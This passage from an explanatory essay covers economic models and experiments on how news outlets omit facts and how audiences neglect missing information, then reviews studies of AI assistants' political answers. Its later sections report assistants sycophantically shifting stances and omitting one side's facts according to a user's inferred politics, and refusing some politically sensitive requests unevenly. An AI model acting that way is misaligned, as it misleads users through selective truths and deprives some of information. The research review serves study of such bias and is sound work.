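But quantity can't be the whole explanation. Political advertisers reach people repeatedly and usually change few votes, and Guess and colleagues' participants kept up their new reading for eight weeks, but their opinions changed little. It also matters whether the new source tells people things they don't know. The Beijing students read about events their own media couldn't report, and the Fox News viewers heard about infection rates abroad. An American who reads a few more HuffPost articles during an election campaign has probably already heard most of what they report. Bram's newsletter experiment fits this account, since the story that changed readers' minds was probably the one that surprised them most.

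This explanation is partly a guess made after the results were known. No experiment has varied the amount of news and its novelty separately, and the experiments also differed in country, year, medium and survey questions. Researchers who measured factual beliefs were more likely to find changes than those who measured opinions, so some of the null results might have been different if the questions had been different.

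Some effects may last because people keep using the new source. Many of the Beijing students went on reading foreign news and kept their new views, while most of the Fox News viewers returned to their old channel and their old beliefs. The students apparently hadn't known what the foreign press offered until somebody paid them to read it. The Fox News viewers had known about CNN for decades and had already decided against it, and watching it for a month didn't improve their opinion of it.

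## Why don't audiences correct for what is left out?

Viewers seldom know what a channel could have reported, and experiments show that many people ignore missing information even when they know the rule that removed it. A viewer who knew that her channel hid bad news about its own party could correct for this by treating silence as a bad sign. Economists showed in 1981 that if everyone reasons this way, a speaker gains nothing by keeping quiet, but news rarely meets the conditions their argument needs.

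### Why silence should look suspicious

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately made the argument about sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do, but it works equally well for politicians. Suppose inspectors give every mayor a certificate that scores her city's roads from 1 to 5, and each score is equally likely. A mayor can publish or withhold her certificate but can't forge one, and she wants voters to think her score is as high as possible.

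If every mayor kept quiet, voters would guess the average, 3, so mayors with a 4 or a 5 would do better to publish. Once they do, voters know that a silent mayor has a 1, 2 or 3, so they guess 2, and mayors with a 3 publish too. That leaves only 1s and 2s silent, so voters guess 1.5, and mayors with a 2 publish. Only mayors with a 1 are still silent, and voters learn as much from their silence as they would from the certificate. Economists call this unravelling.

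This reasoning works only if voters know that the mayor has a certificate and wants to look good, and if publishing it costs her nothing. Voters must also follow the reasoning to the end, and mayors must expect them to.

The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that speakers can hide unfavourable facts when listeners aren't sure they have any facts to share. Suppose the inspectors reach only half of the cities, and a mayor they missed can't prove it. Mayors with a 1 or a 2 can now hide among the uninspected ones. The uninspected mayors make up 50 per cent of all mayors and have an average score of 3, while those hiding a 1 and those hiding a 2 make up 10 per cent each. The average score of silent mayors is therefore (0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.7, or about 2.6. That is better than a 2 and worse than a 3, so mayors with a 3 or higher still publish and those with a 1 or a 2 don't. These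 voters reason correctly and are right about silent mayors on average, but they still overrate every mayor who is hiding a bad score.

News audiences are usually in the position of Dye's voters: they can't tell why a story is missing. When a channel broadcasts nothing about infection rates abroad, the rates may be unremarkable, the reporters may have missed the story, or the editor may have dropped it. Airtime is also limited, so every story takes time from another. Most omissions aren't meant to hide anything, and a viewer who assumed they all were would end up with stranger beliefs than one who never thought about them.

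### One record, four viewers

How much viewers lose depends on what they know about the channel and the events. Suppose an official is equally likely to be good or poor. Each event during her term turns out favourably with probability 0.7 if she is good and 0.4 if she is poor. Ten events occur, four of them favourable, and a channel that favours her reports only those four.

The odds start out even, so the final odds depend only on the evidence. Each favourable event multiplies the odds that the official is good by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75, and each unfavourable event multiplies them by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5.

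Someone who sees all ten events multiplies 1.75⁴ by 0.5⁶ and gets odds of 0.147 to 1 that the official is good, which is a probability of 0.147/1.147, or 13 per cent. A viewer who assumes the four reported events are all that happened leaves out the 0.5⁶. Her odds are 1.75⁴, or 9.38 to 1, which is a probability of 90 per cent.

Now take a viewer who knows that the channel reports every favourable event and no others. If she also knows that ten events occurred, she can work out that six went badly, and she returns to 13 per cent. If she thinks that four events and ten events were equally likely, she has to consider both possibilities:

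- With four events, all of them must have been favourable. The probability is 0.7⁴ = 0.240 under a good official and 0.4⁴ = 0.026 under a poor one.
- With ten events, exactly four must have been favourable, which can happen in 210 different orders. The probability is 210 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3⁶ = 0.037 under a good official and 210 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6⁶ = 0.251 under a poor one.

Averaging the two possibilities gives 0.138 for both a good official and a poor one, so she learns almost nothing from the four reports and stays at 50 per cent.

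| What the viewer knows | Chance she gives that the official is good |
|---|---|
| All ten events | 13% |
| Four reports, the channel's rule, and that ten events occurred | 13% |
| Four reports and the channel's rule, but not whether four or ten events occurred | 50% |
| Four reports, which she takes for everything | 90% |

The viewer at 50 per cent has lost information, but the channel hasn't misled her. If she judged many officials this way, about half of those she rated at 50 per cent would be good. The viewer at 90 per cent watched the same four reports but is confident of something that is probably false.

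Watching for longer makes the trusting viewer's mistake worse. If the record doubles to twenty events, eight of them favourable, someone who sees everything puts the chance that the official is good at 2 per cent, while the trusting viewer puts it at 99 per cent.

Readers can correct for some kinds of distortion more easily than others. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that if an outlet always adds the same amount to a figure, a reader who knows this can subtract it. For example, a reader who knows that the Courier inflates the mayor's approval rating by five points can work out the true rating. Knowing that the Courier drops unfavorable stories helps her much less, because she would also need to know how many there were.

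### Do people correct when they know the rule?

Real viewers might fail to correct for what is left out because nobody has told them how their channel chooses stories. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) told participants how the information they saw was selected. In his experiments at the University of Bonn, a computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants estimated their average. An accurate estimate could earn them up to €18.

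Each participant first saw one of the numbers and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computerised "information source" then showed her every remaining number on the same side of 100 as her guess. It added numbers from the other side only if there were fewer than three of these. The source therefore behaved like a partisan outlet that chooses what to report based on its audience's views. The instructions explained the rule, and participants had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

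In one task, a typical participant saw 150, guessed "above", and then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. The correct estimate is (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6, or 110. Someone who averages only the four visible numbers gets 130.

The median estimate was 120. A control group saw the same four numbers with a 70 in place of each missing one, and its median estimate was 110. The control group had no more information than the others, so the difference came from having to think of the missing numbers rather than seeing them on a screen. This also cost the other participants money, since their estimates across all eight tasks had an expected value of €6.33, compared with €10.32 for the control group's.

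Enke describes each estimate as a mixture of the correct answer and the visible average:

estimate = (1 − χ) × correct answer + χ × visible average + random error

A person with χ = 0 corrects fully for what is missing, and a person with χ = 1 ignores it. In the task above, an estimate of 120 means χ = 0.5. Few people consistently correct about halfway, even though the average χ across all the tasks was 0.49. Only 53 per cent of participants followed a stable rule from one task to the next, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all.

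Across three versions of the experiment, the rule that best fitted a participant's answers was not even approximately correct for 150 of the 224 participants, or about two-thirds. Fifty-one of the 150 ignored the missing numbers entirely, and most of the rest answered inconsistently. Some of the 150 would probably have gone wrong anyway, because about a fifth of the control group also failed to follow the correct rule. The missing numbers may therefore have caused closer to half of the participants to fail.

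Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument more directly with a two-person game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then acted. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

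The senders seem to have understood this. The predictions they made beforehand about what receivers would do were right on average, and those who expected trusting receivers withheld more. Unravelling stops when speakers know that some of their listeners are trusting. Suppose that two-thirds of voters treat a missing road certificate as no news and guess 3, while the other third reason carefully. Mayors who scored 1 or 2 now keep quiet. The careful voters guess 1.5, so the average guess across all voters is 2.5, which is higher than either score.

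### Why the missing facts don't come to mind

People in these experiments could fail to correct for the missing numbers because they never think about them, or because they think about them but can't work out how to correct for them. Outside the laboratory, a reminder could help only those who hadn't thought about what was missing.

In one version of Enke's experiment, participants had to estimate the average of eight numbers after seeing four that the computer had chosen at random. With no biased selection to correct for, they only had to count each missing number as 100, the average of all possible numbers. Many still averaged only the four they could see, about as often as when the selection was biased.

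Another version made the arithmetic harder for some participants but kept the correction equally easy for everyone. Some participants saw easy numbers such as 130, 130, 130 and 130, while others saw harder ones such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. In both groups, every missing number was exactly 70 if the participant had guessed "above". Participants with the harder numbers ignored the missing ones more, by 0.2 to 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1. They probably put more effort into the sums and had less attention left for the missing numbers.

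Another group received a one-line hint to pay attention to the numbers the source had not shown. Average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30, and median neglect from 0.50 to 0.10. Since the hint contained no new information, many people must have been able to make the correction once they thought of it. But some still didn't make it, so difficulty explains part of the problem.

Most other remedies did little. Participants who first did six practice tasks, and learned the true answer after each one, ignored the missing numbers as much as people without practice. This seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' study, in which repeated feedback mattered. Perhaps the lesson was easier to learn in their game because a receiver who guesses wrong after a silence can see that she misread it, whereas a participant whose average of six numbers is wrong could blame her arithmetic. In an earlier series of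 experiments, Enke also showed people the estimates of two others who had received the same selected numbers. People rarely changed their own estimates, even when the others disagreed.

These were laboratory games about numbers, and neglect could be more or less severe with news. A news viewer isn't given the channel's selection rule in writing, and a month of politics is far more complicated than six numbers, so she should find it harder to think of what is missing. But many people already suspect the news of bias, whereas participants in a laboratory are unlikely to suspect that a computer favours high numbers. Gentzkow and colleagues cite a 2011 Pew Research Center survey in which 77 per cent of Americans said that news stories tend to favour one side.

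That suspicion may not help, though, because people on each side think the bias favours the other side. A supporter of the mayor who believes this will suspect that newspapers are hiding the mayor's successes. If she applies that belief to the Courier, she will correct in the wrong direction. The Fox News viewers in Broockman and Kalla's study did come to doubt that their channel would report Trump's misdeeds, but only after watching a rival channel for a month.

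### Why outlets filter towards their audience

Neglect explains why omission can work, but not why outlets so often leave out facts that their own audience would find unwelcome. Gentzkow and Shapiro's 2006 demand-side model can explain this without assuming that people enjoy hearing they are right, though they may. A worked example shows how much a newspaper's reputation can gain from confirming what its readers believe.

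Suppose a reader thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the mayor is honest. She thinks her newspaper is equally likely to be excellent, which means it always finds the truth, or ordinary, which means it finds the truth 80 per cent of the time. She expects either kind of newspaper to print what it finds.

She reckons that an excellent paper has a 70 per cent chance of reporting that the mayor is honest. An ordinary paper has a chance of 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 per cent. If the paper reports that the mayor is honest, the chance that it is excellent rises to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62), or 53 per cent. If it reports that she is dishonest, the same calculation gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38), or 44 per cent. An unexpected report is therefore more likely to come from a less accurate paper.

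Suppose an ordinary paper finds evidence of phantom road repairs. Its reputation with this reader falls to 44 per cent if it prints the story and rises to 53 per cent if it vouches for the mayor instead. A paper whose readers started out suspicious of the mayor would have the opposite incentive. Two papers with no politics of their own could therefore come to resemble the Courier and the Herald. Readers who understand the incentive will trust such reports less, but in the model the slant persists as long as they have no other way to check.

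Gentzkow and Shapiro's model is about misreporting, but an outlet can avoid the same loss of trust by leaving out an unwelcome story. This also explains why readers' neglect of missing facts and outlets' filtering reinforce each other. When an outlet hides the facts its readers wouldn't expect, the remaining coverage doesn't surprise them, so they have no reason to ask what is missing.

### Later evidence and competition

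In the model, papers slant the news less when readers later learn the truth from another source. The ordinary paper with evidence of phantom repairs is 80 per cent accurate, and the mayor had a 70 per cent chance of being honest before that evidence appeared, so the paper should now think there is a 63 per cent chance that she is dishonest. If auditors are certain to settle the question, a paper they prove wrong must be ordinary, and one they prove right has a 56 per cent chance of being excellent. Printing the story then gives the paper an expected reputation of 0.63 × 0.56, or 35 per cent, while vouching for the mayor gives 0.37 × 0.56, or 20 per cent.

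Slanting the story gains the paper 9 points if the truth stays hidden and loses it 15 if the truth emerges, so the paper does better to print what it found whenever the truth has more than about a 38 per cent chance of emerging. The model therefore predicts more slant on questions that nobody ever settles, such as whether a mayor's policies caused a fall in crime, than on questions that are easy to check, such as whether a tram line opened on time.

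Omission probably escapes this discipline more easily than a false statement does. If the Courier wrote that all the repairs had taken place, the auditors' report would prove it wrong, and readers could look up the article. If it wrote nothing about the repairs, the auditors would have no statement to disprove, and readers would have to recall that the paper never covered them. The Courier can also decline to cover the audit, so its readers would need another source to learn what the auditors found.

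Competing outlets can be that source. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, independently owned rivals reduce slant because readers can check one paper's report against another's. Gentzkow and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a model where owners want to influence what readers do. A single outlet will slant its news if its owner cares enough about influence relative to advertising revenue. With two outlets, readers choose the less slanted one, so each owner has a reason to slant slightly less than the other, until neither slants at all. This happens even if both owners support the same party.

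But this second model assumes that readers know how slanted each outlet is before they choose, and that they all want accurate news. Enke's results cast doubt on the first assumption, since people who don't notice what an outlet omits can't punish it by going elsewhere. The second assumption may also be wrong. Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer showed in 2005 that if readers disagree with one another and enjoy having their views confirmed, two competing newspapers will divide the market and slant towards their own readers. Someone who read both could still get a balanced picture.

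Following news from both sides helps even people who never think about missing facts. If a rival channel reports the official's six unfavourable events, a viewer who watches both channels and believes everything arrives at 13 per cent, without knowing either channel's rule for choosing what to report. Competition would then help because people watch both channels, even if neither becomes more honest. However, the viewing data suggest that relatively few partisan viewers watch both.

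### When does omission succeed?

Omission misleads an audience that underestimates how much is being hidden and doesn't get the missing facts elsewhere. If either condition fails, the damage is limited. A viewer who knows her channel's rule may end up uninformed, like the one at 50 per cent, but she won't be confidently wrong. Someone who also watches a rival channel can get the missing facts there, however much she trusts her own.

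Whether audiences notice an omission also depends on the kind of fact. The Courier can't hide the burst main from the 40,000 people who had no water, though it may hide it from readers across the city. It would also struggle to hide an election result, because everyone knows there was an election and expects a result. Infection rates in other countries are much easier to leave out, because few viewers have any experience of them and no fixed date leads people to expect the news.

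This suggests that readers are less likely to notice when an outlet leaves out unscheduled news than when it leaves out news they are waiting for, although no experiment described here has tested that with partisan coverage. If the Courier skips the monthly unemployment figures, a reader who knows when they come out may wonder why. She has no reason to wonder about a missing story on an audit of road repairs if she never knew the audit was under way.

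## Do AI assistants choose different true facts for different sides or users?

AI assistants treat opposing political topics unequally, and many change their answers when given information about a user's politics. But researchers have mostly measured the opinions, tone and refusals in those answers, and have rarely checked which facts they include. The best evidence that assistants leave out facts according to a user's views comes from one study, in which other AI models judged whether an answer had left out one side's case.

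Researchers ask an assistant about opposing topics in the same words to detect a slant that it shows all users. To detect a slant fitted to each user, they ask it the same question while posing as people with different politics.

### Opposing topics, same request

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared how AI models write about opposing topics. The researchers, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, an American research non-profit, made 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. They asked each model to argue for and against each topic.

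When asked to criticise Christianity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced a long list of harms, from covering up sexual abuse to colonialism. When asked to criticise Islam, it refused to make a "blanket attack" and blamed most of the harms it mentioned on particular laws, movements or interpretations. Someone who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to suspect a double standard.

Another AI model then gave two scores. For Sentiment Consistency, it compared the two answers in each pair and rated their differences as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, it rated each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues wanted both scores because a model can look balanced by avoiding every political question, or look helpful by arguing whatever it is told to.

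They also ran a test published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The test checks whether a model treats opposing requests alike, either helping with both or declining both.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
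| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored about 90 per cent on Anthropic's test but only about 40 per cent on Sentiment Consistency. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one judge may be stricter than the other. Still, a model can help both sides equally often but write about them differently. Scores also vary between versions of the same product. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best scores of any leading model, at 47.4 and 87.6 per cent, well above the newer Grok 4.3.

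Neither score shows which side a model favours. Helpfulness Consistency is an average over all the answers, so it doesn't measure consistency directly. A model that fully helped one side and refused to help the other could get the same score as one that partly helped both.

Sentiment Consistency also combines many kinds of bias, which is a bigger problem for studying omission. The judge looks for 38 techniques in seven categories, and only one category covers choosing facts selectively. Others include loaded language and demanding more evidence from one side, so a low score could come from tone alone. The prompts are also requests for praise or criticism, so they call for some one-sidedness, unlike a question such as "How did the mayor do this year?"

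### Can training make a model more consistent?

The last row of the table shows that training can change these scores greatly. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on roughly 1,000 prompts. Half of the training dealt with rhetoric. For each topic in that half, they generated a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, then gave the model the highest reward for answers that a judge placed midway between the two. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but useless answer earned little or nothing. The other half rewarded direct, substantial answers.

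Qwen3-14B's Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent and its Helpfulness Consistency from 51.6 to 95.1 per cent, both higher than any leading model's scores. Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the judges in training and in the final test used the same list of techniques. But the two judges were different AI models, and Qwen3-14B also improved on Anthropic's test, which has quite different prompts.

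An answer midway between two partisan ones isn't necessarily fair, and neither is an account that matches each of the mayor's failures with a success. The training also didn't vary who was asking, so it may not affect how much the assistant fits its answers to the user. Phan and colleagues suggest extending it by replacing the left-leaning and right-leaning examples with one that flatters the user and one that contradicts her.

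### One question, different politics

A slant that an AI assistant seems to show all users may be a response to whoever is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models survey questions that divide Americans by party. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most divisive questions. Adding "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" lowered that share to between 14 and 43 per cent. Introducing the asker as a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 per cent. This change was smaller partly because the share had less room to rise.

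The researchers also asked the models which answer an unidentified questioner wanted to hear. The models picked the Democratic one 75 per cent of the time, and when asked to describe the questioner, they nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. So some of the left-wing lean that researchers have found in AI models may come from the models adjusting their answers to suit researchers. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's explanation of its answers may not match what produces them.

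A user's choice of words can also reveal their politics. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They asked the same questions in each side's vocabulary, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants". Changing the wording reversed the side a model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2 per cent for closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

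The researchers then kept the wording fixed and added a short biography of the user. Answers moved towards the politics stated in the biography in every model they could analyse. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberals and to conservatives was 0.61 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. In this part of the study, the models answered by choosing a number from one to five, so it did not measure which facts they mentioned.

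Real users seldom announce their politics in a formal biography. In Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, scripted users instead revealed their views through small talk, then asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Across 7,500 conversations with six systems, developers' products behaved very differently on abortion:

- GPT-5.5 answered most users and moved towards each one's position.
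- Grok 4.3 moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, and didn't agree with them more when it did.
- Google's Gemma 4 declined to take a position with anyone.

Five of the six systems gave every user much the same answer on climate change and Nazism, but all six agreed with users about whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The five therefore seem able to detect what users think, and developers seem to have trained or programmed them not to tailor their answers on serious subjects.

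Timoneda counts an answer that takes no position as a refusal, even if it sets out both sides at length. A "refusal" in his study may therefore contain more facts than an answer. In general, a change in an assistant's stated opinion reveals little about which facts a user received. An assistant could list the same facts about the mayor for everyone and praise her only to her supporters. Another could decline to judge her in every conversation but tell her supporters about the tram and her critics about the burst main. None of the studies that measure opinions would detect that difference in facts.

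### Do the facts change too?

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, came closer to testing this, using the ChatGPT product itself. They gave it typical Republican or Democratic views on guns, abortion, vaccines and diversity programmes, without naming a party, either through custom instructions, which users write in the settings, or through ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats. They then asked eight questions in new chats.

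ChatGPT's suggestions and vocabulary differed between users with Republican and Democratic custom instructions. When asked for three ways to improve America, it suggested finishing the border barriers to a Republican user and registering voters automatically to a Democratic user. It used "economy" and "local" more often in answers to the Republicans, and "democracy" and "global" more often in answers to the Democrats.

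The researchers asked ChatGPT for three news articles from March 2025, a task close to an editor's choice of stories. They found no relationship between the user's political views and the 30 stories it chose. The only hint of a difference was in six headlines about the end of the ceasefire in Gaza. Three of them named Israel as the side that ended it, but neither of the two shown to Republican users did.

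This study is too small to settle much. The researchers asked most questions only once for each version of the user, and when they asked again on another day, the same user got mostly different news. The answers' wording also suggests that much of the variation was chance, because two Republicans' answers were no more alike than a Republican's and a Democrat's. On average, the answers to the two Republican versions had 23 per cent of their distinct words in common, and the answers to Republicans and Democrats had 24 per cent in common, whether the researchers used memory or custom instructions.

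An assistant that searches the web chooses which sources to use before it chooses which facts to mention. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) examined this choice of sources in 3,000 trials, in which six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections. Hagar fixed the search results in advance and changed only a short note about the user in the model's memory, so any difference in sources came from the model and not from the search engine.

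A note that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, moved the citations towards right-leaning outlets. The note about distrust also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. A note that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 points more likely to be among the first three sources, though such a user may want this.

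A model that relies on different outlets for different users may still give them the same facts, since a left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper may both report the same unemployment figure. But outlets also select stories partly along party lines, so the model could pass on each outlet's omissions. The way a user asks a question could also affect which facts the model leaves out. According to *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Chen and Choi found in 2024 that AI search systems tended to surface information that matched the perspective in the question.

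The most direct evidence about omission comes from Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*. They wrote 450 short, invented news items, each with some evidence that supported the left and some that supported the right. In one, stricter air-quality rules led to 22 per cent more investment in new renewable-energy projects but raised manufacturers' compliance costs by 12 per cent. They asked 13 models to comment on each item, sometimes adding a description of the user's political type, a first-person opinion, or both.

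Three AI judges then voted on whether each response left out one side's facts or arguments while presenting the other's:

| What the model knew about the user | Responses that left out one side |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% |
| Political type | 20% |
| Opinion | 28% |
| Both | 39% |

The effects of the two kinds of information seem to add up. Political type alone raised the rate by 11 points, opinion alone by 19, and both together by 30. But Fu and colleagues found that both together moved the models' overall political position by less than the sum of the two separate shifts.

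These figures don't show which side's facts the models left out. A judge would flag a response that told a conservative only about compliance costs, but also one that told her only about renewable energy. The second kind does occur, as one model, Kimi-K2.5, tended to move away from the opinion a user expressed. Most of the models moved towards it, so many of the omissions probably favoured the user's opinion, but to be sure, the researchers would have to count how many favoured it and how many went against it.

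The instructions also made omission more likely. Fu and colleagues asked for an opinion in no more than 200 words, and people asked for an opinion often argue one side. When the prompt included the user's own opinion, a model could reasonably have used those words to present the user's argument. The human checks on the responses covered political position, and people agreed only moderately with the AI judges, so the 39 per cent figure may be quite inaccurate. The study also tested mostly smaller or older models, and none from Anthropic. Still, the same news item produced more than four times as many one-sided responses when the prompt included the user's type and opinion, which would be hard to explain by the instructions alone.

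### Omissions in summaries and refusals

News summaries are easier to check for omissions because the original article shows what a model could have included, but researchers have mostly judged the overall slant of summaries. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) found that summaries from 27 models often contained more framing than summaries written by people. They use "framing" in the broad sense, so their figures don't separate omission from presentation.

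Studies differ on which side AI summaries favour. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) tested models on equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, so a balanced summary would contain about a third of each. Right-leaning content made up 63 and 66 per cent of the summaries from two versions of Google's Gemma 3, while small versions of Qwen2.5 favoured left-leaning content. Centrist content was always underrepresented, at 4 to 22 per cent.

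*A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite tendency for four models that summarised 1,018 articles from centrist outlets. The better summaries resembled left-leaning coverage of the same events more than right-leaning coverage. But texts can resemble each other in wording even if they include different facts. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* (2026) concludes that summaries from AI browsers reduce political bias.

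*NewsLens* (2026) presents a tool that compares progressive and conservative versions of a story to find facts that both leave out. For coverage of Kashmir, the missing facts included independent checks of casualty figures. Its developers tried the tool on only 15 cases, which they say is too few for statistical conclusions.

An assistant can also withhold political information by refusing to answer. Timoneda cites a study by Urman and Makhortykh in which Google's chatbot refused to answer 90 per cent of questions about Vladimir Putin in Russian but only 19 per cent in English. People who asked in Russian therefore got far less information about him, whatever their politics. Users can see when an assistant has refused to answer and look elsewhere, but nothing warns them when a fluent answer omits a fact.

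The language of a prompt can also affect which side a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) found that nine models tended to support whichever side of an international dispute spoke the prompt's language. They also found that the Chinese model DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side on all five questions about China. This study also measured the models' opinions rather than which facts they mentioned, and a user's language is only a rough guide to her politics.

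None of this research on summaries and refusals seems to vary the user's politics. No published study seems to have given an assistant a fixed list of facts and compared which ones it passes on to users with different politics.

### Why might an assistant leave out unwelcome facts?

Sycophancy is an obvious reason an AI assistant might choose different true facts for different users. An assistant can be sycophantic without saying anything false, and *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy broadly enough to cover failing to correct a user. The usual explanation is that developers train models on people's ratings of answers, and people prefer answers that agree with them.

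Ratings explain less than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human ratings. In one, from the public website Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 28 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable answer in 20 per cent. In the rest, the two were equally agreeable. The difference was a little larger in the second collection and almost zero in the third. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

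Information about the user supplied with the question had a clearer effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user directly before her message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Even a conversation with a different person raised it, so the models weren't simply looking up this user's opinions and repeating them. The Meta researchers who ran the study count leaving out a relevant concern as inappropriate agreement, but these results don't separate such omissions from open agreement.

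*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that sycophancy may have little to do with seeking approval. Models often adopt a claim even when the prompt attributes it to someone other than the user. If this is right, an assistant might tell an angry resident about the burst water main because she has mentioned it and the conversation now contains more about water than about trams, even if the assistant was never trained to please her.

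The two explanations suggest different remedies. If ratings are the cause, developers could ask raters to reward unwelcome but relevant facts. If models simply build on whatever the prompt contains, developers might do better to choose the facts before the model sees the user's profile, and to use the profile only for tone and level of detail. Nobody seems to have tested whether either remedy reduces omission.

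Ratings could still encourage omission in a way that measures of agreement wouldn't detect. A rater can see whether an answer about the mayor is polite and clear, but not that it leaves out the auditors' report. Like many participants in Enke's experiments, raters may ignore what is missing and so fail to mark down answers with important gaps, whether or not they like answers that agree with them.

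### What developers promise and test

Developers' rules for their assistants address slanted selection of facts. OpenAI's Model Spec forbids using it to steer users. Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution it published in January 2026, forbids deliberately creating false impressions through selective framing or technically true statements.

But Timoneda points out that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's public statement on political even-handedness explains how a model should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

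OpenAI's published bias test partly measures selective emphasis. It uses about 500 prompts with varying degrees of political slant, and a grader checks each answer for five kinds of bias, including presenting one reasonable perspective while leaving out others. The slanted prompts also give the model a hint about the user's politics. But the grader judges each answer separately, so it doesn't compare the facts that a liberal and a conservative received. It may also overlook a missing fact for the same reason a user would.

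Anthropic's test compares a model's answers to opposing requests, such as an argument for a policy and an argument against it. It measures whether the model helps both sides equally, not whether two people who ask the same neutral question get the same facts. Anthropic also publishes instructions meant to make Claude even-handed. Phan and colleagues found that adding these instructions made Claude more balanced but less useful, raising Sentiment Consistency and lowering Helpfulness Consistency by about as much.

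### How to count the facts

A direct test would start with a list of verified facts. Suppose the mayor belongs to the left-wing party, and that this year she also opened a new library and bus fares went up. The list then has ten facts, five that help the left and five that help the right. Researchers would ask an assistant "How did the mayor do this year?", once as a left-leaning user and once as a right-leaning one, and record which facts each answer mentions.

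For each user, the slant of the answer is:

slant = (facts that help the left − facts that help the right) / all facts given

The tailoring score is the left-leaning user's slant minus the right-leaning user's slant. Suppose the left-leaning user gets four facts that help the left and one that helps the right, while the right-leaning user gets the reverse:

- Left-leaning user: (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6
- Right-leaning user: (1 − 4) / 5 = −0.6
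- Tailoring score: 0.6 − (−0.6) = 1.2

The score reaches its maximum of 2 when each user hears only facts that help her own side. The assistant in this example scores 1.2, although every sentence it wrote is true.

Averaging the two slants gives a separate measure of how far the assistant favours one side for everyone. Four assistants show why researchers need both numbers:

| Facts given to the left-leaning user | Facts given to the right-leaning user | Tailoring score | Average slant |
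|---|---|---|---|
| 5 left, 5 right | 5 left, 5 right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 left, 1 right | 4 left, 1 right | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 left, 1 right | 1 left, 4 right | 1.2 | 0 |
| 4 left, 1 right | 2 left, 3 right | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Judged by average slant alone, the third assistant would look as fair as the first.

One pair of answers wouldn't prove much, because an assistant's answers vary even without tailoring. An assistant that picked five of the ten facts at random would score 0.4 or more about a third of the time, and 1.2 or more about once in 70 attempts. Over 100 pairs of answers, the random assistant's average score would usually be within 0.1 of zero, so researchers could detect even mild tailoring by repeating the question. Hagar's method would suit this test well, because he can give every user's assistant the same search results and change only the assistant's memory of the user.

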